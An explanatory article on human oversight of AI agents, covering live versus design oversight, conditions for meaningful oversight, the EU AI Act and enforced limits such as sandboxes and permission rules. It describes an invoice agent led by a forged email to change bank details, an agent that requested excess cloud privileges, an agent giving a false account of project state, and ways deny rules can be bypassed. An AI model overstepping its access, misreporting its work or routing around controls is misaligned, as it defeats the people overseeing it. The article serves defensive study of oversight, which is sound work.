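# Human Oversight of AI Agents: Supervising Live Decisions and Overseeing System Design

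## What is the difference between supervising an agent while it runs and overseeing its design?

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) broadly defines human oversight of an AI system as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. Much of the vocabulary comes from an earlier period of automation, when engineers studied the people who supervised autopilots, power stations and industrial robots. Oversight is harder to apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through software tools. A person checking an agent has to follow a long chain of actions instead of the single output that older systems gave.

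People can oversee an agent before or during a run, which is one agent's work on one task, from instruction to result. In design oversight, people decide before the run what the agent is for, what it can reach and what it may do. In live oversight, a person watches the run in progress and can change or stop it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between design time and run time, and adds inspection time, when people examine what the system has done. Examining a single run in this way is post hoc review.

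Supervising an agent while it runs differs from overseeing its design mainly in what the person knows when making a decision. A person overseeing the design has time to think, and her decisions apply to every later run, but she cannot know what the agent will encounter. A live supervisor can see what the agent has encountered but usually has to decide quickly, and each decision applies only to that run.

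### The agent loop

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model alone cannot send an email or pay a bill. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore treats an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the harness, the environment in which actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates the task. The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model instructions and tools, handles passwords and permissions, and runs the actions.

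A run proceeds as a loop. The harness gives the model its context, which holds the instructions, the task and a description of the tools. The model reads the context and reasons about what to do next, often in text that a person can read (its reasoning trace, or chain of thought). It then requests a tool call, a single action in outside software, such as searching a mailbox. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the longer context and chooses again. In the agent-building toolkit from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool call. Answering a question about which files a folder contains may take two or three passes through the loop, while restructuring part of a program and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls.

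The harness sits between the model's request and the action, so people can put controls there. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers attach "hooks", which can change or block a tool call before it runs. An approval prompt, which lets a person allow or refuse one proposed action, works at the same point.

An agent's context also grows as it runs. In the command-line agent that GitHub's *The agent loop* documents, the model receives the full history on every call, including all earlier tool calls and their results. Something the agent reads at step 10 can affect what it does at step 150, after the person watching has forgotten it.

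### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company has fallen behind with its supplier invoices and hands the backlog to an agent with access to its email, ledger and bank payments. The job takes 200 steps, each one pass through the loop. Most of the work is repetitive. The agent finds an invoice in the mailbox, matches it to an order, enters it in the ledger and pays it. At step 84 it opens an email, apparently from a regular supplier, giving new bank details. At step 85 it enters the new account in the ledger. At step 131 it reaches that supplier's invoice, for €18,400, and prepares a payment to the account now in the ledger. The email may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, or it may come from a fraudster.

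The accountant responsible for the backlog can act on this run at several points. Before it starts, she exercises design oversight by choosing the agent's tools and permissions. She might let it read suppliers' bank details but not change them, or cap the size of each payment. As part of the same oversight, she can agree a plan with the agent, for instance that it will enter every invoice before paying any, and will set aside any supplier whose details have changed.

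While the agent is running, she can approve or refuse an action when a prompt appears, such as the payment at step 131. She can watch the tool calls and the reasoning trace as they appear. She can also interrupt, by stopping the run at step 86 or by telling the agent to leave that supplier alone. These are forms of live oversight. After the run, she can check the log and the bank statement. That review may well expose a false account, but only after the money has left.

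### Sheridan's five functions

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the standard account of supervising an automated system while it runs, known as supervisory control. The term draws on an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the term a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, the computer acts on new information by itself, and the person gives only blanket authorisation and occasional adjustments. An AI agent with a mailbox and a payment tool fits the strict sense well.

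Their report divides the supervisor's behaviour into five functions, which fall on the invoice run as follows.

| Function | What the supervisor does | On the invoice run | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what the computer should do automatically and when it should stop | Settles which invoices the agent will pay, in what order and up to what sum | Design |
| Teach (or instruct) | Puts the plan into the computer | Writes the agent's instructions and sets its permissions | Design |
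| Monitor | Watches normal operation and makes small adjustments while it continues | Follows the tool calls and adds a remark without stopping the agent | Live |
| Intervene | Breaks into the automatic process to stop a task, start another or take over by hand | Stops the run at step 86 and telephones the supplier | Live |
| Learn | Draws on experience to plan better | Reads the log and writes a new rule about changed bank details | Post hoc review, which feeds the next design |

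Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists six functions rather than five, with a separate one for discovering that the machine has failed or finished. The feedback between the functions matters more than their number. Sheridan and Hennessy describe very short loops within monitoring, intermediate loops from intervention back to new instructions, and long loops from learning back to planning. On the invoice run, these might take seconds, minutes and weeks respectively.

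*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how well Sheridan's scheme for power stations fits language models. The researchers watched 19 experienced software developers work with coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised the agents. Planning had largely absorbed the first round of teaching, because a plan in ordinary language already serves as the agent's instructions. Reviewing the finished work had become a separate stage, and so had waiting, when developers left the agent alone and turned to another agent, other work or, in one case, YouTube. Learning often meant updating files that the agent would read next time. The researchers had shown participants Sheridan's scheme before they drew anything, which may have influenced the diagrams, and short programming sessions are a narrow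 sample of what agents do. But the scheme has no waiting stage, so it probably doesn't explain why one appeared in the diagrams.

The approval prompt at step 131 has no obvious place in the table either, because Sheridan's supervisor interrupts a process that would otherwise continue, while at an approval prompt the process has already stopped.

### In the loop and on the loop

This is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Writers use both phrases loosely, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) tries to define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process can produce no output without her contribution, and on the loop if it produces outputs by default but she can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call the first person a gate and the second a switch.

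The company could set up its payments in two ways. Under the first setting, each payment waits until the accountant approves it. Under the second, each payment goes out after 30 minutes unless she cancels it. Her screen could look almost the same under both. But if she goes to lunch for two hours, the first setting leaves every supplier unpaid and the second pays all of them, including the fraudster. An older scale of automation that Sheridan co-wrote puts approval and veto on neighbouring levels, which implies that they differ only slightly in how much authority the machine has. Baum and Laux object that the person's role changes in kind between the two, and they seem to be right.

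One person can be in the loop for some actions and on the loop for others during a single run. If the agent needs approval for payments but not for ledger entries, the accountant is in the loop for the payment at step 131 and on the loop for the change of bank details at step 85. The question "Is there a human in the loop?" therefore needs an answer for each type of action rather than one for the whole agent.

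Baum and Laux also argue, more disputably, that human oversight proper is always a form of being on the loop. They reason that a person who must approve every output is part of the process she is supposed to oversee, and that if she approves routinely she oversees nothing. Routine approval is a real danger, and one cause is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated prompts. But an accountant who pauses at the prompt, calls the supplier and refuses the payment has overseen the agent in any ordinary sense. Baum and Laux account for this case by allowing one person to be both part of the process and its overseer. It is simpler to count both gates and switches as live oversight, and to ask separately whether the person at either one is paying attention.

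### Where the boundary blurs

Design oversight and live oversight can overlap. A permission rule is a setting that allows, refuses or requires approval for a class of actions. Suppose the accountant writes a rule on Monday that requires approval for any payment above €5,000. On Tuesday, at step 131, the harness compares an €18,400 payment with the limit and halts the run. Writing the rule was design oversight. The rule takes effect only while the agent is running, and it leads to live oversight because a person then has to decide whether to approve the payment.

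Some authors go further and count writing such rules as runtime involvement. Baum and Laux call this involvement anticipatory and distinguish it from ordinary system design by three features: people set the rule while the system is in service, they set it for one particular deployment, and they can revise it based on how the system behaves. Their example is automatic emergency braking in a car. No driver could react quickly enough to correct the braking, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity still influences it in advance. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) applies "in the loop" and "on the loop" to the whole life of a system, from requirements and development to governance. Faas and colleagues use "run-time oversight" in the narrow sense of monitoring and intervening.

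This disagreement comes partly from different ideas of when runtime begins. For the company that sells the agent, the product has been in operation for months by the time the accountant writes her rule on Monday, so her decision falls within runtime. For the accountant, the same decision comes before the run. Baum and Laux also make this point, describing one cycle of design, use and inspection nested inside another. Looking at the single run is more useful for judging what a person could have known, because on Monday nobody had seen the email from step 84. And if "in the loop" covers everyone who shaped the system, as it does in the widest usage, the phrase no longer identifies the person who can stop a payment.

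Some arrangements are borderline however the timing is measured. The agent might spend its first 30 steps reading the mailbox, change nothing, and then propose a plan. When the accountant agrees to the plan, the run has begun and she can see some of its facts, but no action has had an effect yet. Or the agent might finish all 200 steps by noon while the bank holds the payments in a batch until five, so a check at four comes after the agent has stopped. Baum and Laux would still class that check as live supervision with a delay, because their test is whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect.

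### What 200 steps change

Long runs are hard to supervise step by step because they have so many steps. If the accountant spent 20 seconds approving each of the 200 steps, she would spend about 67 minutes on prompts. If she skipped the approvals, small risks would add up. For illustration, if each step carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in the run would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

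In practice, an agent's mistakes are not independent, because later steps rely on the results of earlier ones. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) discusses a recorded run in which a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although its earlier search had found the right one. Later the agent reported that a piece of installation setup was missing, although it was in the source code the agent had inspected. The first mistake was trivial and immediately visible, but the second was a false belief about the state of the project that later actions could rely on. A supervisor who sees the first mistake has to decide, before knowing whether there will be a second, whether to take over, check the agent's later claims more closely or let it continue.

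A harder problem is that the harm may not be visible in any single action. A run's trajectory is its whole sequence of reasoning, actions and results, and it can go wrong while each action looks fine. In the invoice run, reading an email is harmless, and so is updating a supplier's record when the supplier sends new details. By step 131, the agent has a real invoice for the right amount from a known supplier, and an account number that matches the ledger. If the approval prompt shows only the payment, and not what went wrong 47 steps earlier, the accountant has no reason to refuse it.

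Harm can also build up from steps that are each reasonable. The agent might pay forty invoices in an afternoon, all of them due, and leave too little in the account for that month's wages. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for sound reasons, such as a slot that is already full. Over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would reject that pattern if she saw it, but she could not have seen it by looking at any single refusal.

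Once the accountant sees what the agent has done, her options depend on whether its actions can be reversed. Zhu and Cai contrast software replicas, which researchers can reset after a failed trial, with live services and physical settings, where effects may be hard to reverse. They note that even a short call to another program may affect a real bank or hospital. Some of the invoice agent's actions are easier to reverse than others. The accountant can restore the old account number in the ledger within seconds. She can correct a sent email but cannot recall it, and she may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

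Baum and colleagues conclude that correcting agents live or after the fact has a structural limit. A person who steps in on every action cancels the benefit of delegating, and a person who looks only at overall patterns may find the harm already done. They want rules set in advance to complement live oversight and determine when it is used. They argue from the structure of the work and offer no measurements, and the invoice run shows that some oversight between the two extremes is possible. An accountant who saw the payment from step 131 next to the email from step 84 would need to look only once instead of 200 times.

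## What must be true for human oversight to count as meaningful?

The accountant at step 131 sees a prompt and has the authority to refuse, but she may still pay the fraudster. Laws and company policies often call for "effective" or "meaningful" oversight because her presence alone is not enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat the two words as synonyms and try to define them. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to reduce it.

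### Four conditions for an effective overseer

By their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have the causal power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She must have epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide. She must have the self-control to choose any course of action open to her and follow it through. Finally, she must have fitting intentions, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests due weight.

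The accountant probably has causal power. If she refuses and the harness cancels the transfer, she has changed the outcome. But Sterz and colleagues warn against pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button, which only seem to change something. Her refusal would be a pseudo-option if the agent could treat it as a failed payment and send the same sum another way, or if a colleague resubmitted whatever she refused. An unattractive option is still real, so she can refuse even if it may annoy a supplier.

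She most plausibly fails on epistemic access, because the prompt leaves out the email from step 84. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight. It might be enough to add one line to the prompt stating that the supplier's account was changed earlier in the run because of an email. She also has to know what her options do, for instance whether refusing cancels one payment or ends the run.

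A person can lose self-control through drink, lack of sleep or boredom. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Similarly, if the afternoon's first 39 payment prompts were fine, the accountant may click on the fortieth before she has read it. Clicking quickly does not by itself show that she has lost self-control, since Sterz and colleagues regard a worker who hits a stop button by reflex as in control of himself.

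The accountant doesn't want to pay a fraudster, but if her manager judges her by how quickly the backlog shrinks, she also has a reason not to call suppliers, because each call slows her down. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a hiring manager who has to correct unfairness and also invite only the strongest-looking candidates. An accountant who refused every payment to protect herself would also have the wrong intentions, because she would be neglecting the suppliers' interest in being paid.

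Helping her meet one condition can make another harder to meet. If the company put all 131 steps on the prompt, she would have access to the email in principle, but nobody can read that much forty times in an afternoon. Time pressure can affect two conditions at once. A few seconds' warning gives her too little time to understand what is happening, and if the option to refuse disappears quickly enough, she also loses causal power.

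The definition is arguably close to a truism. A person who can prevent a harm, knows how to, is in command of herself and wants to prevent it will usually do so, and the word "sufficient" leaves open how much power or knowledge she needs. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different things. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The conditions are more useful for diagnosing what is missing than as a pass mark. For example, a bigger "refuse" button would not give this accountant what is missing.

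### Control over the whole arrangement

A second tradition looks at the system along with the people around it. It began with autonomous weapons. In 2013, Article 36, a British disarmament group, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and governments then took up the phrase at United Nations talks on conventional weapons. The phrase is appealing because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but few people would say that he controls the attack.

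In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a general account with two conditions, tracking and tracing. As Baum and colleagues restate it, a system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour varies systematically with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reason had been different. The accountant has a reason to pay only what the company owes, and the invoice agent tracks that reason if it would have stopped at an invoice with no matching order. She also has a reason to keep money from impostors. The agent does not track this reason, because it would have changed the ledger and prepared the payment whether the email was genuine or forged.

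Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. That person might be the accountant, or the engineer who let the agent edit bank details. The condition is not met if the software vendor understands the agent but has no say over how the company uses it, and the accountant answers for the payments but has little idea what the agent can do.

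In later work, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, which bear closely on a single action, from distal ones, such as plans, values and the commitments of a role. A self-driving car might respond to every reason to slow down or give way and still fail to track its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. The invoice agent that pays forty due invoices and leaves too little for wages fails in the same way. Baum and colleagues argue for setting rules in advance largely because a system can respond to proximal reasons without tracking distal ones.

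The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same run. Sterz and colleagues assess a person in her role, whereas an agent could in principle satisfy tracking with nobody watching it, if its designers had built it to respond to the right reasons. Meaningful human control therefore allows more of the work to happen in the design, but it also sets a high standard for that design, because the designers have to anticipate which reasons will matter.

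### Dividing the work of oversight

Neither account settles how an organisation should divide the work among its staff. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question with a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that someone has to assign, train people for and give a place in the organisation. A colleague who happens to notice an odd payment is therefore not overseeing the agent.

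The framework has a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who do the job with it, and the rules and constraints they work under. The oversight layer has its own task, staff and organisation, and sometimes its own technology, such as a warning system. It receives information about the system's behaviour from the task layer and sends interventions back.

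Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person halts or overrides individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, someone looks at many tasks together and changes the system or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, a designer watches for gradual changes in the system's performance across many tasks, and a compliance officer orders retraining based on patients' reports.

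In the invoice example, the accountant who answers each prompt provides the first kind of oversight. A colleague who reads a month of logs could notice that the agent never queries a change of bank details, a pattern that no single prompt would reveal. An internal auditor could then insist on a rule for such changes. If the accountant is the only overseer, all three jobs fall to someone who sees one payment at a time.

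Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding things oversight can achieve. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds what the system got wrong and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to intervene on bad outputs and leave good ones alone, reliably enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone. An accountant who stopped a fraudulent payment but also blocked ten genuine ones would have achieved error detection but not synergy.

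They judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, which is a different measure from the four conditions. A company can check before a run whether its accountant has the power and knowledge she needs. To find out whether she reduces harm, it needs many runs and something to compare them with. Reducing harm is what ultimately matters, but fraud may be so rare that a company learns little from a year of runs, so checking the conditions is often the practical substitute.

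### Evidence that presence is not enough

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on overseers. He analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they commonly restrict fully automated decisions or require human discretion. Sterz and colleagues summarise his criticism as saying that the evidence does not show people can reliably combine their judgement with a system's to decide better. People accept wrong outputs and override right ones, and measures such as training or confidence scores help inconsistently. Requiring oversight can then make a flawed system look legitimate. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before any policy relies on them to do it.

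In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on working professionals. Their experiment, run at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who stood in for applicants. These participants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much money to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train two versions of models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

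The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals and asked each to choose between applicants for a job or loan in 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair system's recommendations and a third saw the generic system's. Participants who had a system knew which kind it was, and the researchers told the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

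The warning made little difference, since participants followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. They did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the system.

The recommendations still changed who got chosen. Participants working alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also moved choices against Italians, while the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a system's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to accept its output without enough scrutiny. That conclusion fits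 the low rate of compliance but fits the swing against women less well, and elsewhere they acknowledge that overseers both resisted the systems and absorbed their bias.

The four conditions may explain why the professionals didn't act as a safeguard. They had causal power, because nothing happened until they chose, and they had a plain warning about the generic system. But they probably lacked a reason to act on the warning. The instructions, as Gaudeul and colleagues describe them, did not ask anyone to prevent discrimination, and the pay rewarded picking strong performers. In later interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override a recommendation.

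So the experiment is good evidence about professionals who work beside a system with no particular duty to correct it, but weaker evidence about people whose job is to catch unfair decisions. The stakes were a few euros, and adding up numbers is a poor proxy for a job. The participants also made choices with advice, whereas a person at an agent's approval prompt can click to approve an action the agent has already prepared.

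Sterz and colleagues cite more encouraging evidence, including a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova of an American child-welfare hotline where a tool had been displaying some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They could also draw on information about the case beyond the score, which the accountant cannot do if her prompt shows only the payment. Green seems right that nobody should assume oversight works because a policy requires it, but the hotline study shows that oversight sometimes does work.

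### When the overseer takes the blame

If the accountant approves the payment, the log will show her name beside it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and a human operator can likewise protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious result of badly designed oversight because it creates an illusion of control, in which the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

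Sterz and colleagues' definition offers a reply, because they hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, the first three of their conditions. On this view, if the prompt hid the change of bank details, the accountant was not responsible for stopping the payment, even though she clicked "approve". Her employer may have been responsible if it knew about the risk and could have designed a better prompt.

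Even if the argument is sound, it may do little for the accountant, because it concerns what people ought to conclude, and an employer's disciplinary panel may conclude something else. Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their account as a model for legal responsibility, and they note that making overseers answerable can backfire. Having to explain herself may keep the accountant attentive, but if she must file a report every time she overrides the agent, she may stop overriding it.

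*Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on how overseers judge themselves. After a drone crash in the study's scenario, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. These self-judgments fit the conditions for responsibility quite well. But the crumple zone concerns how managers, courts and the public judge an overseer, and they may not agree that she had no choice.

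Baum and colleagues respond differently, by moving responsibility towards whoever set the agent's rules. Under what they call strict moral answerability, the person who delegated the work has to answer for what the agent did even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. Owing people an answer is milder than deserving blame, and it rests on what she did when she had time to think. But it could still leave one employee answering for a decision that her company's budget or software vendor largely determined.

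### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Its rules on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk, either because they are part of certain regulated products or because they are used in sensitive areas such as employment, education or policing. The Act does not define an "agent". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

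*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists an accounting agent as high-risk if it evaluates creditworthiness. An agent that only matches and pays invoices would probably fall outside the oversight rules, however much money it moved. If the same company used an agent to screen job applications, that agent would be high-risk.

A company can't keep its AI system from being classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act by adding a human approver. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The classification depends on the system's purpose and the area in which people use it. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the draft also treats a general-purpose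 product as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

Article 14 places most oversight duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

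The article then lists five things the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues match them to their own conditions, using the March 2024 text. The recruitment agent in the last column is an illustration.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition | With an agent that screens job applications |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | The recruiter knows that the agent misreads scanned CVs and can see when it skips one |
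| Stay aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control | She knows that she may drift into accepting every ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | She knows that a score of 70 compares candidates and does not predict success in the job |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control | She can put a rejected candidate back on the list |
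| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Causal power, self-control | She can halt the run before rejection emails go out |

Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the Act because it regulates conduct rather than motives. Its penalties give companies a reason to comply, but they do not resolve the conflict facing a recruiter whose manager rewards speed. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list covers understanding the system's output but not its input. This matters more for agents than for most systems, because the problem may be something the agent has read, like the email at step 84.

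Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the role. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months and, in many cases, tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them. A company that builds its own agent for screening CVs may also count as a provider, and would then have both sets of duties.

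None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and left the core requirements unchanged. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

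Companies have had little official help in applying Article 14 to agents. The May draft guidelines cover which systems are high-risk, and Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) notes that they are non-binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists other guidelines the Commission planned for 2026, on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. Nannini and colleagues found no guidance specifically on agents from the Commission's AI Office as of early 2026.

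Europe's standards bodies are drafting a technical standard, prEN 18229-1, that should eventually supply more detail on logging, transparency and human oversight. In early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft, and the standards programme was planned to finish in the last quarter of the year. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Sterz and colleagues warn that this protection depends on the quality of the standard, because a court could still find the oversight ineffective.

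### Does Article 14 cover every action?

This leaves room for dispute about what Article 14 requires for an agent that takes hundreds of actions. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on the Commission's Futurium discussion platform, argues that oversight has to work action by action. Its example is an agent permitted to read, export and delete data. Each action may pass a safety check before deployment, even though the three in sequence amount to theft. The post therefore calls for a recorded decision to allow each consequential action, refuse it or send it to a person.

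Remy Wehrung, replying to the post, would start by asking why anyone gave the agent all three permissions together. He reads Article 14 as also requiring companies to justify the authority they delegate. He compares agents to bank employees, whom regulators supervise through accountability and audits rather than by reviewing every keystroke. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answers that banks do score every transaction for risk and send a small fraction to a person. He adds that a company's justification for its permissions means little unless outsiders can check what the agent did with them.

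By the end of the exchange, the two men largely agree that a company needs both. Their posts have no official standing, and Sirkkavaara also promotes a monitoring tool of the kind the post recommends. But the exchange separates two easily confused claims. One is that something should check each action, which software can do. The other is that a person should approve each action, which neither man defends.

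Baum and colleagues defend the main alternative, that rules set before a run arguably count as oversight under Article 14. The article's requirement that oversight measures suit the system's autonomy and context gives this view some support, as does its special rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Under that rule, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Much of the rule would be unnecessary if Article 14 already required a person to approve every output of every high-risk system.

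However, the wording counts against relying on advance rules alone. An overseer must be able to override the output "in any particular situation" and interrupt the system, which she can't do if nobody is in a position to notice a problem. The most natural reading is that a person must be able to intervene in any action that matters, but need not approve each one. A recruitment agent might meet this requirement by holding its rejection emails until evening and showing the recruiter the unusual cases. It probably would not meet it by sending each email immediately under rules set last month, with a stop button on a screen that nobody watches. No court has settled the matter, and the word "proportionate" is open to interpretation.

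Some lawyers doubt that the article suits agents. Gardhouse and colleagues consider its approach ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, and to choose the points at which a person must give approval, particularly before actions that are hard to reverse. It applies to agents in any sector, so it would cover the invoice agent that the EU's oversight rules probably miss, but compliance is voluntary.

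## How much can be settled in the design before the agent starts?

Suppose the accountant decides that the agent must never change a supplier's bank details. She can write that rule in the agent's instructions, or she can give the agent a ledger login that can read those details but not edit them. The model will probably follow the instruction, but with the read-only login, the ledger will reject the change at step 85 even if the email leads the model to attempt it.

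Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps the two apart. Developers write standing instructions in a text file called CLAUDE.md and set permission rules separately. Anthropic explains that the instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the program around the model enforces the permission rules. The invoice company could use several measures of each kind.

| Means | On the invoice run | What enforces it | What can still go wrong |
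|---|---|---|---|
| Limited credentials (the logins and keys the agent holds) | A ledger login that cannot edit bank details | The ledger | The agent misuses access that it needs for the job |
| Spending limit | Payments of at most €20,000 a day | The bank | A fraudulent payment below the limit goes through |
| Sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what actions can affect) | Commands can reach one folder and no websites | The operating system | The agent damages files inside the folder |
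| Permission rule | Payments above €5,000 need approval | The harness | The agent reaches the same result through an action the rule does not cover |
| Absolute prohibition | Nobody using the agent can let it delete ledger entries | The harness, under an administrator's settings | The prohibition is too narrow, or blocks a deletion the company needs |
| Pre-deployment test | A trial run with forged emails | Nothing, since a test only provides evidence | Real forgeries differ from the trial ones |
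| Written instruction | "Set aside any supplier whose details have changed" | Only the model's compliance | The model overlooks or misreads the sentence |

### Limits the system enforces

Limiting an agent's credentials gives one of the firmest guarantees, because the limits hold even when an email has fooled the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal run in which someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated reviewer, a model that judges an agent's actions during the run, caught the mismatch. If the agent's own login had been unable to grant such roles, the cloud service would have refused the request whether or not the reviewer caught it.

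But credentials cannot distinguish good from bad uses of a power that the job requires. The invoice agent must be able to pay suppliers, and the payment at step 131 looks ordinary to the bank. A spending limit reduces what a mistake can cost but does not identify the mistake. The type of limit also matters. A €5,000 cap on each payment would not stop the agent from paying forty small invoices that together leave too little for wages, but a cap on the daily total might.

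A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can do. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, the operating system enforces the boundary regardless of what a command does, and the boundary also covers any program the command starts. It does not cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which permission rules govern instead. Blocking a folder in only the sandbox or only the permission rules may therefore leave the agent able to reach it.

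Claude Code always checks rules that deny an action first, then those that require approval, then those that allow it, so a denial overrides any exception written elsewhere. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a rule denies a whole tool, the program removes that tool from the model's context, so the model has no information about it. A narrower deny rule leaves the tool in place and blocks only the calls that match.

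The weak point of such rules is that they usually match a command's name, not its effect. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes settings intended to block all web access. They deny the agent's two web tools and three download commands but allow every other shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A few lines of Python could therefore request a web page without using any of the denied commands. The settings also turn on a sandbox, which might stop the script, but they specify no network limits for the sandbox. Listing what an agent may do is generally safer than listing what it may not, because a forgotten entry then leads to a permission prompt instead of unintended access.

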